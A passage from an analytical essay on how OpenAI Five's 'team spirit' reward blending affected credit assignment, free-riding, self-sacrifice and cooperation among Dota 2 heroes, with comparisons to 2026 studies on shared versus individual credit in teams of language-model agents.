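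The improvement was small, a little over one TrueSkill point, which is less than the usual difference between identical small-scale runs. But it shows that the shaped reward could fail to distinguish between two agents when one was better at winning. Raising team spirit to 1 wouldn't fix this, because the team's average would still include the rewards for gold, health and experience.

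## The effect on credit assignment

All of OpenAI's schedules started with a low team spirit. Berner and colleagues explain that a lower value reduces gradient variance early in training. Gradient variance is the random scatter in estimates of how the network should change. With less of it, each hero gets a clearer signal about whether it is fighting well. But a hero trained on a selfish reward also learns to ignore what its actions do for its teammates.

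### Noise and the wrong target

PPO reinforces an action when the reward that follows exceeds the value function's prediction. The difference between the two is called the advantage. But the reward also reflects other events in the game, and team spirit determines how much of it is the hero's own rather than the team's.

Suppose that early in a game a support restores its own health from half to full. Meanwhile, its carry is fighting an enemy hero on the other side of the map. The loser of that fight falls from full health to zero and dies, and the winner takes no damage and gains 300 gold and 300 experience. Each event adds the following to the support's final reward:

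| Event | τ = 0 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The support heals itself | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| The carry wins its fight | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| The carry loses its fight | −0.36 | −0.96 |

Even at τ = 0, the outcome of the fight affects the support's reward, because the zero-sum subtraction includes the enemy's gains and losses. Winning rather than losing changes the support's reward by 0.96, while healing earns 0.56. At τ = 1, the difference between winning and losing grows to 1.92 and the reward for healing shrinks to 0.11. The algorithm will therefore often make healing less likely just because the carry lost, or much more likely because it won. These errors cancel out over many games, but each update uses a limited batch of play, and the errors that remain in that batch push the network in a random direction.

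Now suppose the support instead spends a tenth of its mana to heal the carry. At τ = 0, it gets nothing for the carry's health and loses 0.075 for the mana, so its immediate reward for the heal is negative no matter how many games it plays. At τ = 1, it gets a fifth of the team's net gain, or about 0.10.

Statisticians call this second kind of error bias. Collecting more data reduces variance but not bias, because the average still settles on the wrong answer. Raising team spirit makes the heroes' reward signal noisier but less biased, so it is closer to what OpenAI wanted.

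### A simple model of the noise

A simple model gives a sense of the size of the problem. Suppose that the raw rewards of all ten heroes vary independently and have the same variance, σ². Multiplying a reward by a weight multiplies its variance by the square of that weight. Using the weights on the hero's own reward, its teammates' and its enemies', the variance of the final reward is

σ² × [(1 − 0.8τ)² + 4(τ/5)² + 5(1/5)²].

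The three terms come from the hero, its four teammates and the five enemies. Dividing each by the total gives its share of the variance. The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much play a hero needs to learn an action's effect. If the action changes one hero's raw reward by a fixed amount, the number of trials needed to detect the change is proportional to the variance of the final reward divided by the square of the weight on that hero's raw reward. The last two columns compare this number with the number a hero needs at τ = 0 to detect an effect on its own raw reward.

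| Team spirit (τ) | Hero's own share of the variance | Teammates' share | Enemies' share | Trials to detect an effect on its own reward | Trials to detect an effect on one teammate's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 0% | 17% | 1 | No number is enough |
| 0.3 | 73% | 2% | 25% | 1.1 | 183 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 7% | 33% | 1.4 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 30% | 24% | 46% | 2.8 | 14 |
| 1 | 10% | 40% | 50% | 8.3 | 8.3 |

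The total variance of a hero's reward falls from 1.2σ² to 0.4σ² as team spirit rises, because averaging smooths out the rewards. The hero's own part falls much faster, so the reward becomes steadier but less informative about what the hero did. Teammates contribute little of the noise when team spirit is low: at τ = 0.3 they account for 2% of the variance, while the enemies account for 25% through the zero-sum subtraction.

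In this model, starting at 0.3 makes more sense than starting at 0, because a hero needs only about 14% more play to learn what its actions do for itself and gets at least a faint signal about what they do for its teammates. Raising team spirit from 0.3 to 0.8, as Rerun did, means a hero needs 2.4 times as much play to learn how its actions affect its own reward, but only one-thirteenth as much to learn how they affect a teammate's. That change is worthwhile only once heroes know how to fight.

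The model leaves out the value function, which removes the part of the reward it can predict. All five heroes see nearly the same information, so if a carry is about to finish off a badly wounded enemy, the support's predicted value can already include its share of the reward. The kill then has little effect on the support's advantage. The unpredictable part of the reward remains, including the effect of randomness in the actions that teammates choose at the same moment. Early in training, the value function predicts poorly because it has had little experience to learn from, so it probably removes less of the noise from teammates. That would be another reason to begin with a low team spirit.

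OpenAI also used generalized advantage estimation, a technique that limits the noise from later events. For each action, it adds up how much better or worse the following steps turned out than forecast, giving each step about 95% of the weight of the one before. The weight halves in just under two seconds of play, so a teammate's lucky kill ten seconds after an action counts only about 2% as much as one at the moment of the action. The same weighting reduces direct credit for the hero's own delayed successes, so the hero has to learn about them mainly through improvements in the forecast.

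Heroes' rewards in the real game aren't independent either. A destroyed tower brings all five members of a team the same reward, which blending doesn't change. Two heroes who fight together tend to gain or lose together. And when a hero kills an enemy, the hero has partly caused the enemy's loss, so some of the enemy noise in the model is useful information. The percentages are therefore a guide to the direction and rough size of the effect.

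OpenAI added shaped rewards for gold, health and kills to make credit assignment easier, but Berner and colleagues warn that these rewards may "backfire" and increase the variance if a hero receives them for a teammate's good action. Once the team shares these frequent rewards, each one that is informative for the hero who earned it adds noise for the other four.

### Free-riding

With team spirit at 1, a hero that stands still all game gets the same reward as the teammate that wins it. This seems to encourage free-riding, which in economics happens when people would have to do all the work themselves but share the benefit with others, so each leaves the work to someone else.

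A fully shared reward removes that motive because it also averages the losses from deaths, lost health and spent mana across the team. If an idle hero could add 5 to the team's total reward by joining a fight, joining would raise its own reward by 1. A hero that can contribute therefore never does best by staying idle.

Training may not reveal this, because the idle hero's reward depends mostly on its teammates and so rises and falls for reasons unrelated to standing still. If a hero falls behind while its teammates learn to fight well, its clumsy attempts to join in may also get it killed and hurt the team more than staying away would. It could then learn to stay away before it has learned to be useful.

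OpenAI Five had some protection against this, because all five heroes used the same network and training games used random line-ups. The network couldn't become idle in general without the whole team becoming idle, but it could still learn to do too little with particular heroes or in particular situations. A low team spirit early in training also helps, because a hero that collects no gold or experience then misses most of the available reward.

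### OpenAI's comparison of fixed values

Berner and colleagues at OpenAI tested the case for a low starting value by training agents from scratch with different fixed values of team spirit. They counted how many versions of the network each agent went through before it first reached a given TrueSkill rating, and compared this with the number for the standard agent.

The agent with team spirit at 0 learned fastest at first, up to a rating of about 125. Agents at 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook it, and the one at 0.5 was the fastest to reach 150 and 175. The best value therefore rose as the agents improved, which would make sense if clear individual feedback matters most early in training.

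The evidence is limited, though. OpenAI's small-scale experiments generally lasted about a week and used batches of about 123,000 steps, an eighth the size of Rerun's. Berner and colleagues say it was impractical to repeat every experiment, so they judged the uncertainty by the 2-point variation between identical runs. The team spirit comparison seems to belong to the same series, although they don't restate these details for it. A small difference between two neighbouring values, such as 0.3 and 0.5, could easily be chance. The change in the best value, from 0 at the start to 0.5 later, is more convincing because it fits a pattern across several ratings.

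The experiments' small batches may also have favoured low team spirit. Gradient variance falls roughly in proportion to the amount of play averaged over, so an experiment with an eighth of Rerun's batch size has about eight times the variance. Rerun could probably have used a higher team spirit at the same rating. If so, its 13 days at 0.3 may have been longer than necessary, since 0.5 was already faster at a rating of 150 even with the smaller batches.

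The comparison also did not test a gradual increase in team spirit. Each agent kept one value throughout, so an agent at 0.5 that reached 175 quickly had also learned its first skills at 0.5. An agent that began at 0 and switched to 0.5 on reaching 125 might have been faster. And because a higher team spirit makes towers worth more relative to a hero's own gold, some of the difference between the agents may come from their different objectives rather than from the noise.

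Most importantly, the comparison stopped at a rating of 175, and Rerun's team spirit didn't start to rise until 210. An agent at 210 would beat one at 175 in practically every game. The results support starting with low team spirit but don't directly show which value is best for a strong agent. Berner and colleagues only hypothesize that a value of 1 is best later in training.

In another experiment, OpenAI rewarded an agent based only on whether it won or lost. Every hero on a team received the same reward, so team spirit made no difference, and the agent reached its rating of 155 without any individual feedback. After watching its games, Berner and colleagues judged that it played the opening less effectively than the normal agent but had learned to coordinate fights later in the game. Individual reward therefore speeds up learning but isn't necessary. It's impossible to say how much of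 the delay came from sharing the reward, because the reward also arrived only once, at the end of each game.

### When sharing makes credit clearer

A shared reward adds noise, but it can also help an agent discover actions that are useful because of what they allow a teammate to do. Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023) studied both effects in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, using teams that split their rewards equally, as OpenAI Five did at τ = 1.

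Radke and colleagues' simplest example has two places. The first is a switch that turns on a reward, *r*, at the second, and collecting the reward turns it off again. An agent on its own gets nothing for visiting the switch and has to work out that its later reward depended on that visit. In a team of *n*, the agent at the switch immediately gets at least *r*/*n* if a teammate is collecting the reward at that moment. Radke and colleagues prove that in some environments a larger team makes this kind of immediate reward more likely.

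The payment also gets smaller as the team grows. Suppose each teammate has an even chance of being at the second place while the reward is available. The expected payment for visiting the switch is then at least

(*r*/*n*) × (1 − 0.5^(*n* − 1)).

This comes to 0.25*r* for a team of two or three, 0.19*r* for a team of five and 0.10*r* for a team of ten. A Dota support that places a ward is in much the same position as the agent at the switch. OpenAI's table lists no reward for placing a ward, but a teammate may get a kill because of what the ward reveals. With team spirit above 0, some of the reward for the kill goes to the support.

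But averaging also rewards agents for useless things they happened to be doing when a teammate succeeded. Radke and colleagues measure how much information an action gives about the agent's future reward. They compare the range of rewards that follow that action with the range that follow when the agent might choose any action in the same situation. If the two ranges are nearly identical for every action, the agent can't learn which action to choose. In the extreme case, an environment spreads the same total reward evenly over all possible actions, so the agent has no reason to prefer any of them.

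They conclude that teammates help learning up to a point, after which a larger team can do worse than a smaller one, and their experiments in standard multi-agent test environments support this. Their agents learned separately, in populations whose interests partly conflicted, while OpenAI Five used one network for teams of a fixed size, so their results don't show whether five heroes were too many to share a reward. The results do weaken the assumption that a fully shared reward must be best because it matches the team's goal, since an agent also has to be able to learn from that reward.

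### Isolating one hero's contribution

Team spirit makes the signal clearer by changing the goal, but other methods leave the goal unchanged. A difference reward gives an agent the team's reward minus an estimate of what the team would have received if that agent had acted differently. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that Wolpert and Tumer proposed in 2001, which subtracts the average reward over all the actions the agent might have chosen, keeping everyone else's actions fixed. Suppose a support is equally likely to attack or wait, and its team would get 10 if it attacked and 8 if it waited. An attack then earns 10 − 9 = 1. If its teammates were playing badly and the two outcomes were 2 and 0, an attack would still earn 2 − 1 = 1, so their bad play wouldn't affect the support's reward for attacking, and attacking would still rank above waiting. The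 amount subtracted is called a counterfactual baseline, and because it doesn't depend on the action the agent chose, it can't change which action is best for the team. It is hard to know what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The training system can replay the game with a different action, which is slow, or it can train another network, a critic, to estimate the result. A critic for Dota 2 would have to handle more than 10¹⁹ joint choices at every step, because each of the five heroes has at least 8,000 available actions on average.

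### Later results from teams of language models

In 2026, researchers training teams of language models faced the same choice between shared and individual credit, and they reached different conclusions. Most used a method that runs several attempts at each task and compares each attempt's reward with the average across those attempts. With shared credit, every agent in an attempt gets the same score, whatever it contributed.

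Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, argue that shared credit is enough. They trained a model with 120 billion parameters to work as an organisation in which a chief executive agent can hire up to eight specialists. The agents share one network and communicate through a message board. Apart from penalties for faulty tool calls, every word an agent generates gets the same credit, based on the organisation's total reward, even in the longest training episodes, which lasted over five hours. The average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% before reinforcement learning to 51.8% after 200 training steps, with improvements on 12 of the 16.

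The result shows that nine agents can learn from a single shared score. It doesn't show whether individual credit would have worked better, because the comparison is with the same model before reinforcement learning. Zarov and colleagues also cite earlier research on cooperative tasks, in which agents trained on the team's reward alone with PPO, the algorithm OpenAI Five used, did as well as those trained with methods designed for credit assignment. But they note that the developers of another system, Kimi K2.5, trained only the agent that coordinates the others, partly because it was unclear how to divide the credit.

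Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, also gave every agent its team's score. They trained teams of four identical small language models, with eight separate attempts at each problem. Training reinforced behaviour that was common in successful teams and rare in failed ones, and on average had no effect on behaviour common to both. In one task, each agent received a private number, and the team succeeded if any member submitted the complete sorted list. Teams trained with a shared reward succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 13% when each agent received a reward only for its own correct list.

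The individual reward caused free-riding. Sending a number helped only the other agents, so more and more agents waited to read their teammates' messages first, and many eventually stopped sending anything. With the shared reward, about half of the teams early in training also included an agent that never sent its number. By the end, though, about 80% of teams had settled on having each agent send one message to everyone. The shared reward gave four agents a clear enough signal to learn that not sending their numbers hurt the team.

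In a second task, the agents searched a maze and could report which branches they had already explored. Each agent could find the exit alone, and the reports helped each one earn its own reward. Success did not differ significantly between individual and shared rewards. The choice of reward mattered only when helping a teammate earned the helper nothing. Jha and colleagues ran each training condition once, on two tasks, and their comparison changed the reward itself. The comparison is strong evidence that a selfish reward can train agents toward the wrong goal, but it doesn't test whether a better division of credit would have improved on the shared score.

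Deshmukh and colleagues tested that directly by keeping the team's reward the same and changing only how credit was assigned. Their method, COSAC, is for agents that act one after another. It fits a model that predicts the team's reward by summing a contribution from each agent's action, with extra terms for pairs of actions where necessary. It then uses the agents' current policies to simulate what the later agents would do after different choices. Each agent gets credit for how much its action changed the expected team reward.

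In a simulated game, each agent picked one of four actions in turn and the team received one reward. The table gives the average shortfall from the best possible result during training, so lower numbers are better:

| Agents in the team | Shared credit | COSAC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.116 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.116 | 0.115 |
| 6 | 0.119 | 0.107 |
| 8 | 0.119 | 0.103 |
| 10 | 0.125 | 0.102 |

Shared credit was slightly better with two agents, the two methods were equal with four, and COSAC's lead grew as more agents were added. This fits Deshmukh and colleagues' calculation that the variance of shared credit increases in proportion to team size. A third method, which replayed the game to measure each agent's effect, did much worse than either, with shortfalls of 0.244 to 0.273. Each replay used part of a fixed budget of reward evaluations, leaving fewer for training.

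The results with language models were less decisive. In one experiment, four models planned, wrote, reviewed and finished short programs. COSAC's average score during training was 0.948, compared with 0.867 for shared credit. The difference was on the edge of statistical significance (*p* = 0.051), and 81% of it came from one of the ten tasks. The two methods reached the same final score in 22 of 30 paired runs, so the benefit was mostly faster learning. In another experiment, where four models answered science questions, COSAC had its clearest lead when the reward required all of them to agree on the correct answer. When each model was rewarded for its own correct answers, shared credit finished slightly ahead, at 0.922 compared with 0.903, though the margins of error overlapped.

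The results may disagree partly because some systems had more data to average out the noise. The programming teams in Deshmukh and colleagues' experiment made 12 attempts per update, and each agent trained its own version of the model. Zarov and colleagues used at least 200 groups of 16 attempts per update, all training a single network. OpenAI Five was much closer to the second case, with one network for all five heroes and batches of about a million steps or more. This could explain how skilled heroes kept improving on a fully shared reward in the last months before the match with OG, though they might have learned faster with separate credit for each hero.

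## When a hero gains by sacrificing itself

A hero that gives something up for a teammate loses some of its own raw reward and gets a share of the teammate's gain. Team spirit (τ) sets how much the loss and the gain each count toward the hero's final reward, so it determines which sacrifices training reinforces.

### The break-even rule

Suppose a hero gives up an amount *c* of raw reward and its teammates gain a total of *b* as a result. With the weights worked out earlier, 1 − 0.8τ for its own raw reward and τ/5 for each teammate's, its final reward changes by

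*b*τ/5 − *c*(1 − 0.8τ),

which is positive only if

*b*/*c* > (5 − 4τ)/τ.

Solving for team spirit gives the same rule in another form: the sacrifice pays if τ is greater than 5 / (4 + *b*/*c*).

| Team spirit (τ) | Benefit to teammates needed for each unit of cost |
|---|---|
| 0 | No benefit is enough |
| 0.3 | 12.7 |
| 0.5 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 1 |

The team's total raw reward rises whenever *b* is greater than *c*. A hero's blended reward rises under the same condition only at τ = 1. At τ = 0.8, where Rerun finished, a hero's blended reward still falls if it makes a sacrifice that brings its teammates twice what it gives up.

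In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton derived a rule of the same form for when natural selection favours an animal that helps a relative but reproduces less as a result. The rule is *rb* > *c*, where *b* is the relative's gain, *c* is the helper's loss and *r* measures how closely the two are related: 1/8 for first cousins, 1/2 for full siblings and 1 for identical twins. Replacing *r* with τ/(5 − 4τ) gives the rule for heroes. A teammate's gain counts as much as a first cousin's would at a team spirit of about 0.42, a full sibling's at 0.83 and an identical twin's at 1.

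In this comparison, team spirit corresponds to relatedness, even though OpenAI Five's heroes all had the same parameters. Training reinforces each hero's actions according to that hero's own final reward, so at τ = 0 a support gets no credit for healing its carry. Treating the parameters as genes can mislead, because it would make the heroes identical twins at every value of τ.

### A support that dies for its carry

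Suppose a support dies while holding off an enemy, and this lets its carry collect 400 gold that it would otherwise have missed. The death costs the support 1 and the gold brings the carry 2.4. Leaving aside health and whatever the enemy gains, the support's final reward changes as follows:

| Team spirit (τ) | From its own death | From the carry's gold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |
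| 0.3 | −0.76 | +0.14 | −0.62 |
| 0.5 | −0.60 | +0.24 | −0.36 |
| 0.8 | −0.36 | +0.38 | +0.02 |
| 1 | −0.20 | +0.48 | +0.28 |

The support breaks even at a team spirit of about 0.78. During the first two weeks of training, Rerun's heroes would have learned to avoid this death. After that, they would have had almost no reason to prefer either choice.

Health may not matter much. A hero that falls from full health to zero loses another 2 of raw reward, but it probably gets this back when it reappears at its base, since the reward counts gains in health as well as losses. Berner and colleagues don't say whether reappearing counts as a gain. If it doesn't, a hero that dies from full health loses 3 of raw reward in total, and 400 gold isn't enough to make up for that even at τ = 1.

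The enemy's gain matters more. In the lone kill worked through earlier, the killer's raw reward was 1.8, and the zero-sum subtraction takes a fifth of that, 0.36, from every hero on the dead hero's team. With this included, the support loses 0.08 at τ = 1 instead of gaining 0.28. The carry has to collect much more gold before the death is worthwhile:

| Team spirit (τ) | Gold needed, ignoring the enemy's gain | Gold needed if the killer gains 1.8 |
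|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2,111 | 3,111 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| 0.8 | 375 | 750 |
| 1 | 167 | 467 |

Killing a poor support usually earns less gold than killing a rich carry, so the real figure for a support may lie between the two columns.

Sometimes either the support or the carry will die. If the support stays behind to cover the carry's escape, it takes a penalty of 1 and spares the carry the same penalty. At τ = 1 the two penalties cancel, and any gold the carry then collects is a net gain. At τ = 0.8 the carry would have to collect another 208 gold for the support to break even, and at τ = 0.3 another 1,944. The enemy's smaller reward for killing the poorer hero would lower these figures slightly.

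### A death that buys a tower

A sacrifice can also earn the whole team a later reward, and then team spirit matters much less. Each hero receives the full 2.25 for a tier-one tower at any value of τ. A hero that dies to draw the enemy away from the tower can therefore gain more reward than it loses, even without a share of its teammates' gold, as long as discounting doesn't shrink the tower's reward too much.

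The table below assumes that the tower falls one minute after the death. It reduces the tower's reward by applying both the discount and the game-time scaling, and it ignores what the enemy gains from the kill. The last column gives the smallest increase in the team's chance of taking the tower that would offset the reward the hero loses by dying.

| Training settings | τ | Time horizon | Cost of the death | Value of the tower | Increase in chance needed |
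|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | 0 | 60 seconds | 1.00 | 0.79 | Impossible |
| Start of the long run | 0.3 | 60 seconds | 0.76 | 0.79 | 97 points |
| Start of Rerun | 0.3 | 180 seconds | 0.76 | 1.53 | 50 points |
| Hypothetical | 0 | 840 seconds | 1.00 | 1.99 | 50 points |
| End of Rerun | 0.8 | 360 seconds | 0.36 | 1.81 | 20 points |
| End of the long run | 1 | 840 seconds | 0.20 | 1.99 | 10 points |

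At the start of the long training run, a hero gained by dying only if its death turned a nearly hopeless attack into a nearly certain one. By the end, the death only had to raise the chance of success by a tenth. But a completely selfish hero with the longest horizon would accept the same trade as Rerun's heroes did at the start of their training. OpenAI raised both team spirit and the horizon during training, and someone who watches a hero die for a tower can't tell whether it trained with a high team spirit or just a long horizon.

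These figures describe what the reward favours, but the network still had to learn it. An action gets almost no direct credit for an event a minute later, so the value function first had to learn that a tower is likely to fall when its defenders are chasing someone elsewhere.

In the first game against OG, it would have been pointless for two of OpenAI Five's heroes to die for a tower. Berner and colleagues describe Gyrocopter and Crystal Maiden attacking a tier-one tower until OG's heroes chased them away. Creeps destroyed the tower on their own half a minute later, so staying to die could have brought it down only a little sooner.

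### The safe-lane trade

The best-known sacrifice in accounts of OpenAI Five's play was its own safe lane, the side lane where a team can collect gold with the least danger. OpenAI reported that the June 2018 agent repeatedly gave up this lane in exchange for control of the enemy's safe lane, which moved the fighting to the side that the enemy found harder to defend. Brooke Chan, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, described it to The Register as giving up vulnerable territory to take some of the opponent's.

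The whole team made this trade. Losing a tier-one tower lowers every hero's reward by as much as capturing one raises it, so an even exchange cancels out at any value of τ. If the team then takes the tier-two tower behind the one it captured, each hero is ahead by 3. A hero that usually farmed in the abandoned lane might lose some gold, but could make it up in the lane its team had captured.

Human professionals had arrived at the same tactic because they wanted to win. OpenAI said it was already the prevailing approach in professional play. The commentator Blitz (William Lee) said he learned it only after eight years, when the professionals on Team Liquid told him about it.

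The June agent also grouped its heroes to attack towers when they could have been collecting gold. OpenAI took this as evidence that the agent was planning over a long horizon. That description fits better than self-sacrifice, because each hero gave up a small reward of its own for a larger one that it would also receive.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder, said in The Verge's *AI bots trained for 180 years a day to beat humans* that the bots would "sacrifice a lane or abandon a hero for the greater good". Abandoning a hero differs from self-sacrifice because the heroes that leave aren't the ones that die. It is also weak evidence of high team spirit. In the lone-kill example, each teammate of the dead hero loses 0.36 at τ = 0 and 0.56 at τ = 1, so a selfish hero has less reason to stay and help. At τ = 1, leaving makes sense only when a rescue would lose the team more reward than the death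 would.

Team spirit increased over the course of training, so a hero that dies for its team late in a game doesn't do so because its team spirit has risen since the start. The Verge also reported, incorrectly, that team spirit increased during each match, with heroes starting out selfish and becoming more cooperative.

### "Five selfless players"

Blitz had played against and commentated on the June 2018 agent. He said it felt like "five selfless players that know a good general strategy", in a remark OpenAI published with its announcement. He was an experienced opponent, so this is good evidence that the heroes coordinated unusually well. But he was describing their teamwork overall and didn't mention any particular hero giving something up. Five players who all benefit from attacking together could give the same impression.

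### Gold for the supports

In almost every game, human supports sacrifice gold and experience by leaving them to their carry. OpenAI Five's supports did this less. OpenAI said that the June 2018 agent departed from the usual practice at the time by giving supports a lot of early gold and experience, which let the team's damage peak sooner and helped it press for a quick win.

*What can we learn from OpenAI* (2019), a replay analysis by the Dota statistics site Dotabuff, found that when OpenAI Five played OG, it still spread gold and levels more evenly than human teams do. It had no "sacrificed" supports still at level three and without boots ten minutes into the game. Its better farmers pulled ahead later, but never by as much as in human teams. Berner and colleagues write that the agent had learned over time to concentrate resources in its strongest heroes, as humans do. Both descriptions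 can be true if the agent had moved towards the human pattern without fully reaching it.

The supports in the agent that beat OG were probably not greedy, because the agent had been training for months with team spirit at 1. At that setting, 100 gold adds 0.12 to every hero's final reward, whichever hero collects it, so the only reason to prefer one hero over another is what the gold will do for the team later. Training apparently led to five fairly strong heroes, though habits from the earlier period of lower team spirit may have remained if they did little harm.

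It isn't clear which heroes were giving up gold to others, because Dotabuff doesn't report which hero in each lane took the last hits. The carries may have left creeps for the supports, or the supports may have found gold elsewhere on the map.

A commenter on the article also saw unselfishness in how the heroes bought wards when the team needed them and left a lane to help a teammate without stopping for one more creep. The ward buying came from OpenAI's hand-written rules, which used the network's prediction of which hero would finish the game with the least wealth to decide who bought shared items such as wards. Spending the gold also didn't reduce the hero's reward.

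The network controlled the second habit, which could be a real but small sacrifice. Suppose the hero leaves behind 40 gold, worth 0.24, and saves a teammate from the penalty of 1 for dying. The benefit is about 4.2 times the loss, so counting only those two amounts, the hero gains if team spirit is above 0.61. But a hero that joins a fight may also get a share of a kill. Dotabuff attributes the constant movement between lanes to this, explaining that a kill almost always brings in more than the hero loses by making the trip.

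### Buybacks and attacks at low health

From about level nine, most of OpenAI Five's heroes bought themselves back into the game immediately after dying, often when Dotabuff could see no urgent need. A human who did this would give up gold meant for items. Buying back didn't reduce the program's reward at the time, because heroes kept the reward for gold they had spent. It only left them less gold for later purchases. Dotabuff thought they did this to resume collecting experience, which benefits the hero itself. The network had controlled buybacks since December 2018, and they would have made any kind of death less of a setback.

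Attacks by badly wounded heroes look more like self-sacrifice. Human players tend to be careful when their hero is low on health, but Berner and colleagues wrote that the final agent "seemed to have a very finely-tuned understanding" of when such an attack was worth the risk. They were loosely summarising players' comments and had not measured how often these attacks succeeded.

The lone-kill example suggests that such attacks did not need team spirit. Suppose a wounded hero can retreat and gain nothing, or attack and either kill its opponent or die to it, with the same gold and experience at stake on both sides. At τ = 0, the hero gains 2.00 from a kill and loses 1.36 from a death, so attacking is better than retreating if it wins more than about 40% of the time. At τ = 1, it gains or loses 0.56, so it has to win more than half the time. Raising team spirit makes the hero slightly more cautious,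 because its own gold from the kill no longer outweighs the gold the enemy would get for killing it.

Players had noticed the same boldness in the version that won the exhibition in August 2018. Merlini, who played against it, said in PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* that the bots "dived" him as soon as the first wave of creeps arrived. Diving means chasing an enemy into the range of its own tower. His teammate Fogged said that human teams often pause to judge whether they are stronger, while the program attacked instantly. A dive could be a sacrifice if one hero took the tower's fire so that another could get the kill. Neither player described this, and the behavior they described sounds more like confidence about winning the fight.

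The clearest claim that one hero died for another comes from the commentator Sheever, who played in an April 2019 match with mixed teams of humans and AI. In remarks published by OpenAI, she said her bot teammate "gave his life for me". By her account, it had followed her into a bad decision. It may have been protecting her or joining an attack that it predicted would succeed.

The program's forecasts could help settle such cases. Berner and colleagues trained part of the network to predict the chance of winning, and they published its predictions for the first game against OG. If a hero passed up an easy escape and the forecast rose as the hero died, that would suggest a useful sacrifice. The deaths they point out came about five minutes into the game, when OpenAI Five unexpectedly lost three heroes in quick succession and its forecast fell, so these were not useful sacrifices.

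### Sacrifice without altruism

Biologists often call an action altruistic if it leaves the one who does it worse off and benefits someone else, whatever the reason for it. In everyday speech, altruism also implies concern for the other's welfare. A support that dies so that its carry can collect 400 gold fits the biologists' description if the effects are measured in raw reward, because the support loses 1 and the carry gains 2.4.

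At τ = 1, the same support gains 0.28 in final reward, before accounting for the enemy's gain. It hasn't given up anything that training taught it to pursue. All five heroes receive the same final reward at that setting, so none has a separate interest to sacrifice. The formula would be the same if the heroes were five limbs of a single player, and we wouldn't call it altruism if that player risked a hand to save an arm. The formula therefore doesn't show that OpenAI built concern for teammates into the reward, although one could describe it that way, much as an economist might include other people's income in a person's preferences.

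The training system used reward to adjust the network before the heroes played and beat OG in April 2019. The heroes weren't responding to reward during the match, and Berner and colleagues don't list it among the network's inputs. A hero that died for its team was doing what had tended to raise the team's average reward in training, so its death isn't evidence that it wanted to help the others.

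A stricter test of altruism would be whether a hero lowers its own final reward to help a teammate. This can't happen at τ = 1, where any change in final reward is the same for both. It could have happened in Rerun at τ = 0.8, if a hero lost individual reward by dying and its teammates gained less than 2.25 times that amount. Each time, training would have made the hero less likely to repeat that choice, even when it was good for the team.

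## Cooperation between heroes and its possible causes

Much of OpenAI Five's teamwork involved no sacrifice. Its heroes fought as a group and attacked towers together, which could benefit each of them, and they coordinated without sending one another messages. OpenAI's developers attributed this cooperation partly to team spirit, but several other features of the system could also have produced it.

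### Coordinating without messages

At every step, the copies of the network on a team received almost the same input. For every visible hero, the input gave its position, the direction it was facing, its mana and its health over the last 16 steps, or about two seconds. It also showed whether the hero was attacking, using an ability or teleporting, and where a teleport would take it. Only a few inputs differed between copies, such as the distance from each unit to the copy's own hero.

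A hero could therefore follow its teammates' actions without receiving messages from them. The researcher Alex Irpan wrote on his blog in June 2018 that he had expected the heroes to need at least a list of one another's actions, but then realised that they could work these out from changes in the input. If a teammate loses mana and one of its abilities becomes unavailable for a while, it has just used that ability. Irpan thought cooperation wasn't that surprising given so much information. Berner and colleagues put the program's average reaction time at 217 milliseconds, so a hero could follow up a teammate's spell about a fifth of a second later.

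Heroes sometimes have to make matching choices at the same moment, before any of them can react to the others, and having identical parameters helps them do this. Suppose five heroes face two equally good enemy targets. If each hero picks at random, the chance that all five pick the same enemy is about 6%. If the shared network has learned to pick one of the two 95% of the time, perhaps because that enemy is slightly closer to its own tower, the chance rises to 77%.

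The same uniformity would be a problem if only one hero should defend a tower while the other four stay where they are. Each copy of the network receives a signal marking which hero it controls, so the network can learn to send the support and keep the carry in place.

The cross-hero pool, which combined a quarter of the processed input from all five copies, may also have helped the heroes cooperate. Berner and colleagues added it so heroes could use the few inputs that only a teammate received. They never tested the system without those inputs and say the system may not have needed them.

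OpenAI also looked for signs of planning in the first game against OG, to find out whether a hero that hit a tower had been planning to attack it or was just doing as much damage as it could in the next few seconds. They trained small extra networks to predict, from each hero's LSTM memory, whether that hero would soon help destroy a particular building. The predictions gave less weight to more distant events, with a time horizon of two minutes, so they aren't ordinary probabilities. OpenAI kept this training from changing the main network, so the predictions had to rely on information already in the memory.

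For several buildings, all five heroes' forecasts predicted an attack, and all five took part. For a few others, the forecasts left out one or two heroes, and the replay shows those heroes busy elsewhere on the map. The forecasts also changed when heroes broke off an attack. When all five heroes attacked OG's second tower in the middle lane, a few defenders arrived just before it fell. Most of the attackers chased them away from the tower, and those attackers' forecasts dropped.

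Each hero's memory therefore held information about what that hero would do next, and the heroes often had the same target. They didn't necessarily share a plan, because if five heroes are already standing beside a tower, their positions alone are enough to predict an attack. Each forecast also covered only that hero's own actions, so it's unclear how well a hero anticipated its teammates.

### Stealing kills and saving teammates

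Gershgorn (2018) reported in the Quartz article *OpenAI built gaming bots that can work as a team* that, according to the developers, the heroes at first played selfishly and stole kills from one another, but began to work together as OpenAI raised team spirit. Brooke Chan of OpenAI said that they "start caring more about team fighting, and saving one another". Like The Verge, Gershgorn mistakenly described the change as happening during a match.

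The reward formula supports both parts of this account. Suppose a hero takes the killing blow on an enemy that a teammate was about to finish off, and earns 200 gold more than an assist would bring. The extra gold is worth 1.2 and the deduction for a kill is 0.6, so stealing the kill moves 0.6 of raw reward from the teammate to the thief and leaves the team's total unchanged. The thief's final reward therefore rises by 0.6 × (1 − τ), which shrinks as team spirit rises and reaches zero at τ = 1. Even a completely selfish hero would gain from stealing a kill only if the killing blow brought more than 100 gold above the value of an assist, because the deduction cancels the first 100.

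Now suppose a hero can save a teammate from the lone kill in the earlier example. The rescue spares the teammate the penalty of 1 for dying and denies the enemy 1.8. Leaving out changes in the teammate's health, the rescuer comes out ahead if it gives up less raw reward than

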